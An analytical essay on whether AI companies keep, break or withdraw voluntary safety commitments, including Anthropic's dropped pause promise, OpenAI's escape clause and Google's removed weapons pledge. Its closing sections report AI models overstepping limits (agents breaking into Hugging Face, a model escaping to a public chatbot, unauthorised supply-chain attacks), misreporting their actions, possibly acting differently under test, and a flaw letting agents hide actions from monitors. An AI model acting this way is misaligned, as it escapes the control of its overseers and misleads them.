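| Better audits raise the chance of proof to 90 percent | 10 | 18 | 6 | Reverses openly |
| Audits as at the start, but stricter amendment rules | 10 | 12 | 15 | Keeps the promise |
| Stricter amendment rules, but vague wording cuts the chance of proof to 20 percent | 10 | 4 | 15 | Commits a breach |
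| Stricter amendment rules and clear wording, but a more valuable model | 25 | 12 | 15 | Commits a breach |

Better audits don't change the company's decision in the second row, because openly reversing its promise was already easier for it than cheating. This weakens the case that embedded evaluators will make companies keep their promises. Audits may still help by pushing a company that would have cheated to reverse its promise openly, so the public at least knows the promise no longer holds.

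Stricter amendment rules make it harder for a company to escape a promise by rewriting it, but they work only if the company would also have trouble hiding a breach. Vague wording makes hiding one much easier. Schelling called this sort of escape casuistry. A negotiator who wants to give way looks for a new reading of his original commitment under which he hasn't given way. Anthropic's first threshold, for instance, depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people to make weapons. A company that made a promise in those words could decide that its new model's help was not significant. It might be right, but if it was wrong, an auditor would struggle to prove a breach.

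How much an open reversal hurts a company also depends on how many people notice it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that the company promised in 2023 to define its next level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it had a model that needed the level below, ASL-3. In May 2025 it treated Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anyone who read only the main version history would have missed the removal of the promise, which was discussed in a linked document that marked up the changes.

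A company that drops a promise a year before it has a dangerous model will attract less anger than one that does so on release day. thezvi gives Anthropic credit for announcing its change early, when it could have quietly rewritten the policy just before a launch. The credit is fair, because early notice gives other people time to respond. But this also means a company faces the least backlash if it drops a promise before the promise has required it to give anything up.

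The last row of the table is the most discouraging, because if the gain from breaking a promise grows fast enough, it will exceed any penalty that readers, employees and trustees can impose. Only a party with the power to stop the release could then make the company keep its promise. Each reversal may also make the next one easier, since the second company to drop a promise can say that it is only following the first.

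The test leaves out conscience. Some managers will keep a promise at a loss because they gave their word, and others may release a model they sincerely believe is safe without doing this calculation. People outside the company also can't measure the numbers the test requires. Prediction markets can show roughly whether people expect a company to keep its promise. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, once thought there was a substantial chance that the company's policy would force it to pause at some point. Habryka set up a market on the question, and in April 2026, after Anthropic had changed the policy, thezvi described the market's estimate as about zero.

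### Should promises be hard to reverse?

All this assumes the promise is worth keeping. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky, who led the work on the version that replaced this commitment in February 2026, argued at the time that rigid promises can bind a company to the wrong measures. He has an obvious interest in defending his employer, but he had also spent more than a year observing the old promise's effects inside the company.

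One of Karnofsky's complaints is that the promise directed effort to the wrong places. Anthropic worked hard on limiting how fast data could leave its systems, because model weights are large files and a thief would need a long time to copy them over a slow connection. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but he worries that Anthropic neglected duller security work that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

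Karnofsky also thought the next level of safeguards was out of reach. Most people at Anthropic understood it to require protecting the model weights from government-backed hackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would need such protection within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in that time without a pause that might last years. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope the deadline never came. He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little and might help its competitors.

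His most troubling complaint is that the promise gave people a powerful reason to conclude that a model had not crossed one of the higher thresholds, because Anthropic would have to stop or slow down if it declared that one had. Karnofsky does not think the company made unreasonable judgements, but he says he felt this pressure. The fourth row of the table would lead us to expect it. When a company cannot easily change its promise and its own staff decide whether the promise applies, the temptation shifts from changing the promise to deciding that it does not apply.

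Karnofsky prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable, and relies on embarrassment to make people meet them. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says that the goals in its safety roadmap are public and that it will openly grade itself on them, but that they are not hard commitments. One goal is for its own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays bounties to do the same. Such a goal gives staff something definite to work on, but a company that misses it can still release its next model.

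Habryka replied that a company cannot learn which firm commitments work best by trying them out, because a commitment it is only trying out isn't firm. He thought Anthropic was right to drop the old policy, which he called unworkable and said the company should never have published. But he also thought that those who break a promise should answer for it, even when they are right to break it.

Other critics stress what people gave up in return for the promise. thezvi says that many people who worried about AI had treated the policy as a compromise, accepting that Anthropic was building powerful models because it would stop if it could not make them safe. Any who held back criticism or took jobs at the company on that basis cannot now undo those choices, so their complaint would stand even if the new policy were better.

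Karnofsky answers that the policy always allowed for revision, and that he has seen surprisingly few specific accounts of who promised what and who relied on it. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a firmer commitment. Habryka's conversations are at least some evidence of reliance, although they rest on one man's memory. There is also a written exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger answered that the conditions were very clear and suggested that the critic had not read the policy. He has since said he meant only that the policy made clear where the lines were, not that they would never move, but a reader could easily have taken him to mean both.

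Karnofsky also denies that Anthropic could change the policy at will, saying that he began pushing for the new version in February 2025 and needed a year to get it. The delay shows that the old promise had some force. But most of the resistance he describes was inside the company, and outsiders could not tell how strong it was or whether it would last.

Karnofsky's complaints are strongest against promises that specify particular safeguards years in advance, and weaker against a promise about who decides. A company could promise not to release a model above a threshold until an outside reviewer agreed that the safeguards were good enough, and leave the reviewer free to judge them by the best current knowledge. This would also take the decision away from the staff who are under pressure. However, the company would have to trust the reviewer a great deal, because it would find it hard to rebut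 an unfair verdict in public without revealing secrets. The arrangement also would not solve the problem of a careless rival close behind.

### Ways to allow change without making it free

A company could promise to give notice before weakening a commitment. This would work mainly by reducing what the company gains from the change. In the starting example, the company gains 10 by dropping its promise and loses 6 if it does so openly. If each month of waiting reduces the gain by 2, perhaps because a rival is about to launch a similar model, then three months' notice reduces it to 4, and the company does better to keep its promise. Employees and officials would also have time to object. Anthropic currently doesn't have to give advance notice, because it can publish a change on the day it takes effect.

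The waiting period should apply only when the company weakens a safeguard, so that it can strengthen or repair one at once. People will sometimes disagree about whether a change weakens a safeguard. If a company replaces a strict filter that blocks many innocent questions with a looser one and better monitoring, it may sincerely call this an improvement.

Someone outside the company could settle such disputes and decide whether to consent to the change. Anthropic's policy favours something like this for the whole industry, with third parties determining whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate. Schelling's story of the cancelled bet suggests choosing a guardian who gains nothing by releasing the company. In a footnote on a different bargaining problem, he imagined institutions whose success would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. A body that guarded the promises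 of many AI companies might have a similar reason to be firm, since nobody would value its guarantee if it let one of them off lightly. It might also be too firm, because people would blame it for approving a change that led to a disaster but would rarely notice the harm from refusing a sensible one. Requiring it to decide by a deadline and explain any refusal would reduce that problem.

Publishing the reasons for a reversal is the easiest safeguard to adopt, and the Seoul signatories have already agreed to do it. To be useful, the explanation should cover what the company has learned since it made the promise, and whether it has, or expects to have soon, a model that the old wording would have required it to hold back. Discovering that a safeguard does not work is a very different reason from discovering how much a delay would cost. Good reasons make a reversal easier by persuading people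 that it is justified, which is appropriate provided that someone outside the company can check the facts.

Companies could also make firmer promises for shorter periods. A company can make a reasonable guess about what safeguards it will need over the next twelve months, but it cannot know what it will need in 2030. The danger is that it will let the promise lapse just before finishing the model it was meant to cover. To guard against this, it could promise for twelve months and renew every six. If it declined to renew, the existing promise would still hold for six months, and everyone would know that it was ending.

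## Have companies kept, broken or withdrawn their promises?

AI companies have been making promises of this kind since 2018, so the theory can now be compared with what they have done. The record is better evidence of reversals than of compliance, because anyone can compare two versions of a published policy, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is following the current one.

### The White House commitments

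The most thorough check of promises still in force covers those made to the Biden White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly shown by the end of 2024.

The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models. They looked for answers only in what the companies had published, and gave a point only if this was enough to show that a company had done what it promised. Two researchers separately answered all 480 questions (30 for each company). They agreed on 363, about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments. For example, the companies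 had promised to work on "protecting children" without specifying what that would involve.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Nvidia scored 50. Apple scored lowest, with 13, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. xAI never signed these commitments, so it is the only company in the White House Accord without a score.

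| Commitment | Average score | Example of what a company had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Watermarks, or other records of where an image came from |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | Capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations |
| Research risks to society | 55% | A trust and safety team with enough resources or authority |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Non-public information given to governments or other companies |
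| Red-team models | 35% | Tests by outsiders as well as by staff |
| Help with major social problems | 35% | Support for work on problems such as early cancer detection |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | A bounty programme that covers AI systems |
| Protect model weights | 23% | Limits on which employees can reach the weights |

The score for marking sound and images overstates how well the companies did, because half of them made no models that produce either, and many of those got the points without doing anything. The other eight companies averaged 84 percent, which is still the best result for any commitment.

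Red-teaming is closer to an external audit, and the companies did much worse on it. Only eight of the sixteen, not including Microsoft or Amazon, showed that they used outside red-teamers. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their tests covered every danger on the White House's list. Five companies published safety evaluations of their leading models.

The poor result on model weights might reflect secrecy, since describing security measures in detail helps attackers, although for each question about the weights at least one company found something it could safely publish. The average for this commitment is 17 percent in the paper's abstract and 23 percent in its detailed scores, because Palantir gets zero in one place and full marks in the other. Secrecy is a poor excuse for the low score on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where eight companies scored zero, because a bounty works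 only if people know about it.

#### What the scores mean

An average of 53 percent means that outsiders could confirm a little over half of the companies' promises, not that companies broke the rest. Suppose two companies guard their model weights equally well, but only one publishes a description of its precautions. That company could score full marks and the other zero. Neither would have broken its promise, because just one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything.

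Some scores are probably too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even when a company was also doing something that undercut it. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect. Because the scoring is yes-or-no, a serious testing programme and a thin one can also get the same score.

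The study also cannot show that the promises changed what companies did. All sixteen companies described what their models can do, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell them. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent. Both groups had at least fifteen months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect the July group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better.

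The companies did not judge their own compliance reliably. Salesforce counted a bug bounty toward its commitments without specifying that it covered AI systems, and Meta counted documents it had released to everyone as sharing information with other companies and governments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, on what they did to meet each part of it. They praise a page where Anthropic lists its commitments beside its actions.

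The White House commitments did not require companies to hold back dangerous models, so none of the 30 questions covers this, and a company could score 100 percent without giving up any sales.

### The Seoul commitments

At Seoul, sixteen companies promised to withhold dangerous models and to each publish a safety framework by the summit in February 2025. The second promise is much easier to check. In early 2026, GovAI counted twelve companies worldwide with frameworks of this type, including Anthropic. Even if all twelve had signed at Seoul, at least four signatories still had no framework a year after the deadline, unless they published something that GovAI did not consider similar enough to count.

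An outsider can't check whether a company has kept its models below its own threshold of intolerable risk without seeing its private test results and its reasons for thinking that its safeguards work. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports come closest to such a check. METR agreed that the risks it examined were very low, although it found some of Anthropic's evidence weak. This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only one company and a few risks. Most of the other signatories have had no comparable public review.

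### Promises that slipped

Some promises seem to have lapsed without anyone withdrawing them. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, describes two. In spring 2025 Google DeepMind released its flagship model weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and the first version of the report had little detail. Google had promised the White House a report on every significant new release. In September 2023 the White House redefined the promise to cover models more powerful than a company's previous best, which would normally include a new flagship. But the White House set no deadline, so Google could claim that the report was merely late. The delay still mattered because people were deciding whether to use the model during those weeks.

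The other case concerns Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was to choose three of the company's five directors by November 2024, according to its general counsel and incorporation documents. In May 2025 Anthropic's website listed only four directors, so the arrangement appears to have fallen behind schedule. The delay matters because outsiders had been told to regard the trust as a check on management, though it did not make any model more dangerous.

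Altman's pledge of "employee-like access" for embedded evaluators is a more recent example, given the limits Apollo and Transluce have described. In each case, missing details about timing or access make a breach hard to prove, and no one was responsible for deciding whether one had occurred.

The evidence of reversals is clearer. Four changes to companies' promises between February 2025 and February 2026 concern what the companies will build, how well they will guard it, and when they will stop.

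### Google drops its weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025, after almost seven years, Google removed the pledge that Karnofsky had given as his example of a promise that is hard to go back on.

The 2018 text listed four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy: weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, technology whose purpose violates widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and technology likely to cause overall harm. In the last category, Google would still go ahead with technology that posed a material risk of harm, but only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The ban on weapons had no such exception.

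In 2025 Google dropped the bans but kept the exception, promising to weigh each project's benefits against its risks and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The new principles also call for "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). An engineer who objected to working on a missile could once point to a sentence that ruled it out, but now she would have to persuade her managers that the missile's risks were too great. Human Rights Watch (2025) criticised the change on similar grounds. It was not sure how closely Google had followed the old principles, but said employees had at least been able to cite them.

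Google's *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, gives several reasons. Billions of people now use AI, and governments and standards bodies have published their own principles. Google also cites a global competition for leadership in AI, which it thinks democracies should win, and it wants companies and governments that share democratic values to build AI that supports national security. These are reasons to do more work for governments, but they don't explain why Google could no longer rule out weapons while doing other government work, as it had since 2018.

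The word "weapons" does not appear in Google's post. Google placed the change below its annual progress report and a new edition of its Frontier Safety Framework. It left the old principles online with a note saying it had updated them, so readers could find what was missing by comparing the two pages.

#### What followed

Google seems to have given up potential business partly because of the pledge while it was in force. In October 2018 the company stopped bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

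In late April 2026, almost fifteen months after dropping the pledge, Google agreed to let the US Defense Department use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. According to The Decoder, Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, and legal experts say the contract's safety clauses are not binding. Google signed the contract on the same day that about 600 employees sent Pichai an open letter of protest. In 2018 a petition by thousands of employees helped produce the pledge, but current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that staff no longer have that sort of leverage.

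Some employees have looked for other ways to press the company. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported a bid to form what would be the first union at a frontier AI company. At least one DeepMind researcher resigned over the contract.

The old pledge might not have prevented the deal, because it covered technology whose principal purpose is to injure people, and Gemini is a general-purpose model that the military might use mostly for paperwork. But a contract for any lawful purpose could include choosing targets, and the old pledge would have given employees a strong argument for excluding that.

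Google still turns down some weapons work. The Next Web reported that, after an internal ethics review, the company withdrew from a Pentagon contest to develop controls for drone swarms. Its old pledge would almost certainly have required it to withdraw, but next time Google can decide differently without having to explain a change of policy.

This supports part of what Karnofsky said, since it probably was hard for Google to go back on its promise for some years. But employees had done much to obtain that promise, and their ability to defend it depended on their bargaining power, which later declined.

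### OpenAI adds an escape clause

In the 2023 edition of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to release a model only if it rated the risk remaining after safeguards "medium" or lower. The April 2025 edition added that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises that it will first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

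OpenAI reasoned that a safeguard may achieve little if people can already get an equally dangerous system elsewhere. Anthropic had already adopted a similar clause. In 2023 it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. GovAI explains that the second edition of Anthropic's policy greatly broadened the clause, so that it applied if a rival had crossed, or was about to cross, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised that if it ever used the clause, it would acknowledge the danger and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

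OpenAI's version is easier for outsiders to check, because it depends on a public release. Anthropic could have invoked its clause based on its beliefs about a rival's unreleased model. In both versions, though, the company that wants to lower its safeguards also judges whether its rival's are good enough.

A clause like this has no visible effect until a company uses it, which helps explain why few people outside the field noticed it. If OpenAI lowers a safeguard after a rival's release, it will be following its policy. Under the 2023 edition, it would have had to break the policy or rewrite it on the spot, while a risky model awaited release and reporters asked why. OpenAI made it easier to weaken its safeguards later by adding the clause early, when hardly anyone would object.

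### Anthropic narrows its security promise

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed what its ASL-3 safeguards needed to achieve. On 22 May, it used them for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4.

ASL-3 requires Anthropic to protect its model weights from most would-be thieves. The earlier text included the company's own employees among them, except for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In version 2.2, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. It therefore no longer promised to be well protected against, for example, an engineer who runs those systems and sells a copy of the weights to a criminal gang, although it still promised some controls on insiders.

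Anthropic described the change as minor. That may have been right if only a handful of people had such access, but the company did not say how many did. Guarding against the people who keep a system running is very hard, and a company could reasonably decide it had promised too much. But it should then be able to explain what it had learned and why this happened in the week before a launch.

The change attracted little attention. Lovely's article on Opus 4 mainly covers a different promise, to define ASL-4 by the time a model reached ASL-3. A reader pointed out the security change in the comments, and Lovely replied that it was the more significant retreat.

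Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have had to delay Opus 4 without the change. The company said it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold for ASL-3 and was applying the safeguards as a precaution. On a strict reading, it might have been able to release the model with weaker security and still keep its promise. In that case, it did more than its promise required at release, though it had already lowered the standard it would have to meet later.

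Lovely also asked what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. Anthropic's spokesperson objected to the suggestion that the policy could change at any time and pointed out that the board must approve amendments. This requirement is a fair answer to the charge of carelessness, but it does not protect someone who relied on the old wording, because the board can also approve a weaker promise.

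### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made a much bigger change on 24 February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0 of its policy contains only narrower promises to delay, which depend on Anthropic's lead or on its rivals' precautions. Anthropic has since amended the policy several times without restoring the old commitment.

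The old commitment was never absolute, because of the escape clause. The main difference, as GovAI points out, is that Anthropic now starts from the safeguards it already has and will adopt stricter ones if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. It used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if a rival failed to match them. If all its rivals had mediocre safeguards, the old policy would have required Anthropic to announce that it was lowering its standards and explain why. Under the new one it can carry on as before.

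Anthropic dropped other promises at the same time. It no longer specifies in advance what safeguards it will need two levels ahead. It now recommends protection against theft by government hackers for the whole industry, rather than promising it itself. It also removed the threshold at which a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a positive case that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The staff survey that METR criticised concerned this threshold.

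In return, Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and it kept its existing safeguards in place. GovAI's researchers disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because the reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They thought it was better for Anthropic to admit this than to leave a promise in its policy that it would not follow, or to invoke the escape clause and have to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

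#### Why Anthropic changed it, and when

Anthropic mainly argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and denied that the company was making a U-turn. Sam Bowman, a researcher there, wrote that Anthropic had expected more progress on policy and on coordination between companies, and had misjudged what the environment would be like by 2026.

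Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, said that staff could read early discussion of something like the new policy in January 2025, thezvi reports. Version 2.2, published that May, still contained the old commitment. Companies often discuss changes that they never make, but for about a year outsiders were relying on a promise that many of Anthropic's staff knew might not last.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its promise or only withdrew it. It followed its amendment procedure, announced the change and gave reasons, all before it had to pause for any model, which makes the change a reversal rather than a breach. However, thezvi points out that the policy's first edition set a higher bar for altering commitments than Anthropic eventually applied. If so, the company may have followed its procedure but not kept its word about how hard the policy would be to change. Thomas thinks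 the new policy is better, but concedes that the company and many of its employees, himself included, made the old commitments sound much firmer than they were and deserve criticism for it.

Anthropic's policy no longer contains an equivalent of its Seoul promise to withhold dangerous models. Signatories reserved the right to change their approach if they explained why, as Anthropic did, so the company can cite that right in its defence.

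### What the changes cost

If public promises are hard to reverse, we would expect companies to face negative consequences when they reverse them. The table lists the consequences that followed each change. "None known" means only that nobody has publicly linked such a consequence to the change.

| Change | Departures | Lost customers or investment | Public criticism | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
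| Google's weapons pledge, February 2025 | At least one, over the 2026 Pentagon contract | None known; Google later won the contract | Human Rights Watch; later, about 600 employees | None known |
| OpenAI's escape clause, April 2025 | None known | None known | Mostly from specialists | None known |
| Anthropic's security promise, May 2025 | None known | None known | A few specialists | None known |
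| Anthropic's pause commitment, February 2026 | None known | None known | Widespread, in the press and among AI safety researchers | None known |

Criticism was the only consequence that followed every change, and changes that were easier to understand generally drew more of it. Newspapers could explain in a headline that Anthropic had dropped its central safety promise, but the security change was harder to explain because it depended on the definition of an insider.

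The many entries of "none known" are weak evidence that the companies faced no consequences. When someone turns down a job at Anthropic because of the new policy, there is no public record of it, and people who resign often keep their reasons to themselves. Stronger evidence would be, for example, figures showing that applicants who care about safety accepted offers at the same rate before and after the change, but only the companies have such figures.

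There is a little evidence that a mass resignation was never likely. Thomas and Bowman both cared about the old policy, and Thomas wrote of feeling "something like mourning or grief" for its first edition, yet both were willing to stay and defended the change in public. But they are only two people, both of whom chose to speak, and angrier colleagues may have had reasons to keep quiet.

Customers' reactions are harder to judge. Within days of the change, Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Axios links the surge to news of Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Anger about the safety policy could have reduced downloads at the same time, but the charts would show only the overall rise. A cost to Google's investors would be just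 as hard to isolate, because Google announced the end of its weapons pledge shortly before its annual results.

Within a few days of Anthropic weakening its safety policy, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. The department did this because Anthropic kept its commitment to restrict military use, not because of the weaker safety policy. Anthropic faced no visible official penalty for the safety commitment it dropped.

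GovAI's researchers suggest a reason why officials might not have intervened. If Anthropic had released a dangerous model while still promising to pause, they think it would have faced intense scrutiny and perhaps regulation. Anthropic avoided that position by withdrawing the promise first. OpenAI's escape clause works the same way. Google, too, had removed its pledge long before the Pentagon contract that angered so many employees. An early reversal draws less anger and makes it harder for critics to show what the promise would have prevented.

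#### Lost trust

Abandoning or weakening one promise can make people less willing to trust the next. In the discussion that thezvi collected, Ruben Bloom of LessWrong recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. When that no longer held, people pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy as the reason to trust Anthropic, and now the company has weakened that too. Habryka objects to employees calling the new policy a commitment and thinks "intending" would be more accurate. Credibility matters to a company that wants its rivals to believe it will hold back if they do. However, Bloom and Habryka were already critics, and their disappointment does not show how much trust Anthropic has lost among governments or other companies.

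The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky says that, as far as he can recall, AI companies that promise to do something safe and expensive later have broken the promise every time it came due. His only exception is Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with an ethics board, although Google did not keep its side of the bargain.

This is too harsh. Anthropic worked hard on the filters and security it had promised for ASL-3, put them in place before it was sure it needed them, and still promises to maintain them. Google gave up its chance at a very large contract within months of making its weapons pledge. Companies have kept some promises that cost them money. But Yudkowsky is right about the most expensive kind. Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop before it ever had to stop, and OpenAI reserved the right to loosen its own.

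thezvi draws a more hopeful lesson from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. He now expects more from a company taking a particular stand today than from its promise to take one later. A manager who refuses something today knows what the refusal will cost. But a stand of this kind gives other people nothing to plan around, since they learn of it only when it happens, and nobody can count on the next one.

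## Have companies withheld systems they judged dangerous?

Companies have held systems back several times since 2019, and OpenAI did so four times between July and September 2026. It is harder to tell whether they did so because of any promise.

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published a small version but withheld the largest, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, spam and impersonations. It then released larger versions in stages while several universities studied possible misuse, and published the full model in November. OpenAI's Charter contained no threshold that required it to withhold the model or stage its release. GPT-2 looks harmless by later standards, so people often cite it as a false alarm, although OpenAI had called its decision an experiment.

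Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a more serious case. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair important systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's policy does not seem to have required this restriction, because none of its four thresholds concerns customers who use a model for hacking.

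Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had also delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. Such a statement is hard to assess unless the company also explains what its tests found and when it had planned to release the model.

### OpenAI's first training pause

OpenAI has published much more about its own decisions. Immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let each kind of work resume once staff judged it safe. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

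Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued during the pause. But the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone now takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models use.

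OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in and because of early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be extremely good at hacking. It told reporters that the measures were part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). However, OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra only on the night of 6 August, weeks after it had taken the first steps, so the break-in explains those steps better than any threshold does.

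### GPT-6 Astra

The restrictions on Astra are the clearest example of a company doing what a written threshold required. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

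On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Without waiting to be sure, as Karnofsky had recommended, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

By 1 September, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, which it now considered sufficient. OpenAI soon released Astra but limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to give defenders wider access later. Most customers therefore got the model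 some weeks late, and security specialists had to wait longer for the features they wanted most.

In tests where people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on filters and monitoring outside the model to catch the rest.

OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. But an outside assessor, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found in its own simulations that Astra behaved worse than Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on,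 in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol.

AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra may have acted differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. But OpenAI's results alone would have made Astra seem much more reliable at staying within its instructions. AISI had examined the model before its release, but OpenAI decided whether to release it.

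### The second training pause

On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training used a configuration error to reach a public chatbot, although the model was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August, OpenAI had written that it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert had the highest priority, staff took much longer than that.

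OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and the use of tools for its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced this only on 23 October, three weeks later.

During the short pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and now trains its most advanced models with no internet access, a restriction it intends to keep until it has adequate safeguards.

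Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. METR and Redwood Research found several other vulnerabilities in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

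OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning on 29 September, nine days after the incident, so they are better seen as a result of the pause than its cause. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond its instructions without checking with the user, and did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

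Jain said the new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. She said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not name the evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Outsiders therefore could not tell how far short the model had fallen.

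GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its behavior, not its capabilities. The Critical threshold does not explain OpenAI's decision, because the company was already selling a model that had crossed it. The reports did not mention an outside assessor. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release its own potentially dangerous product.

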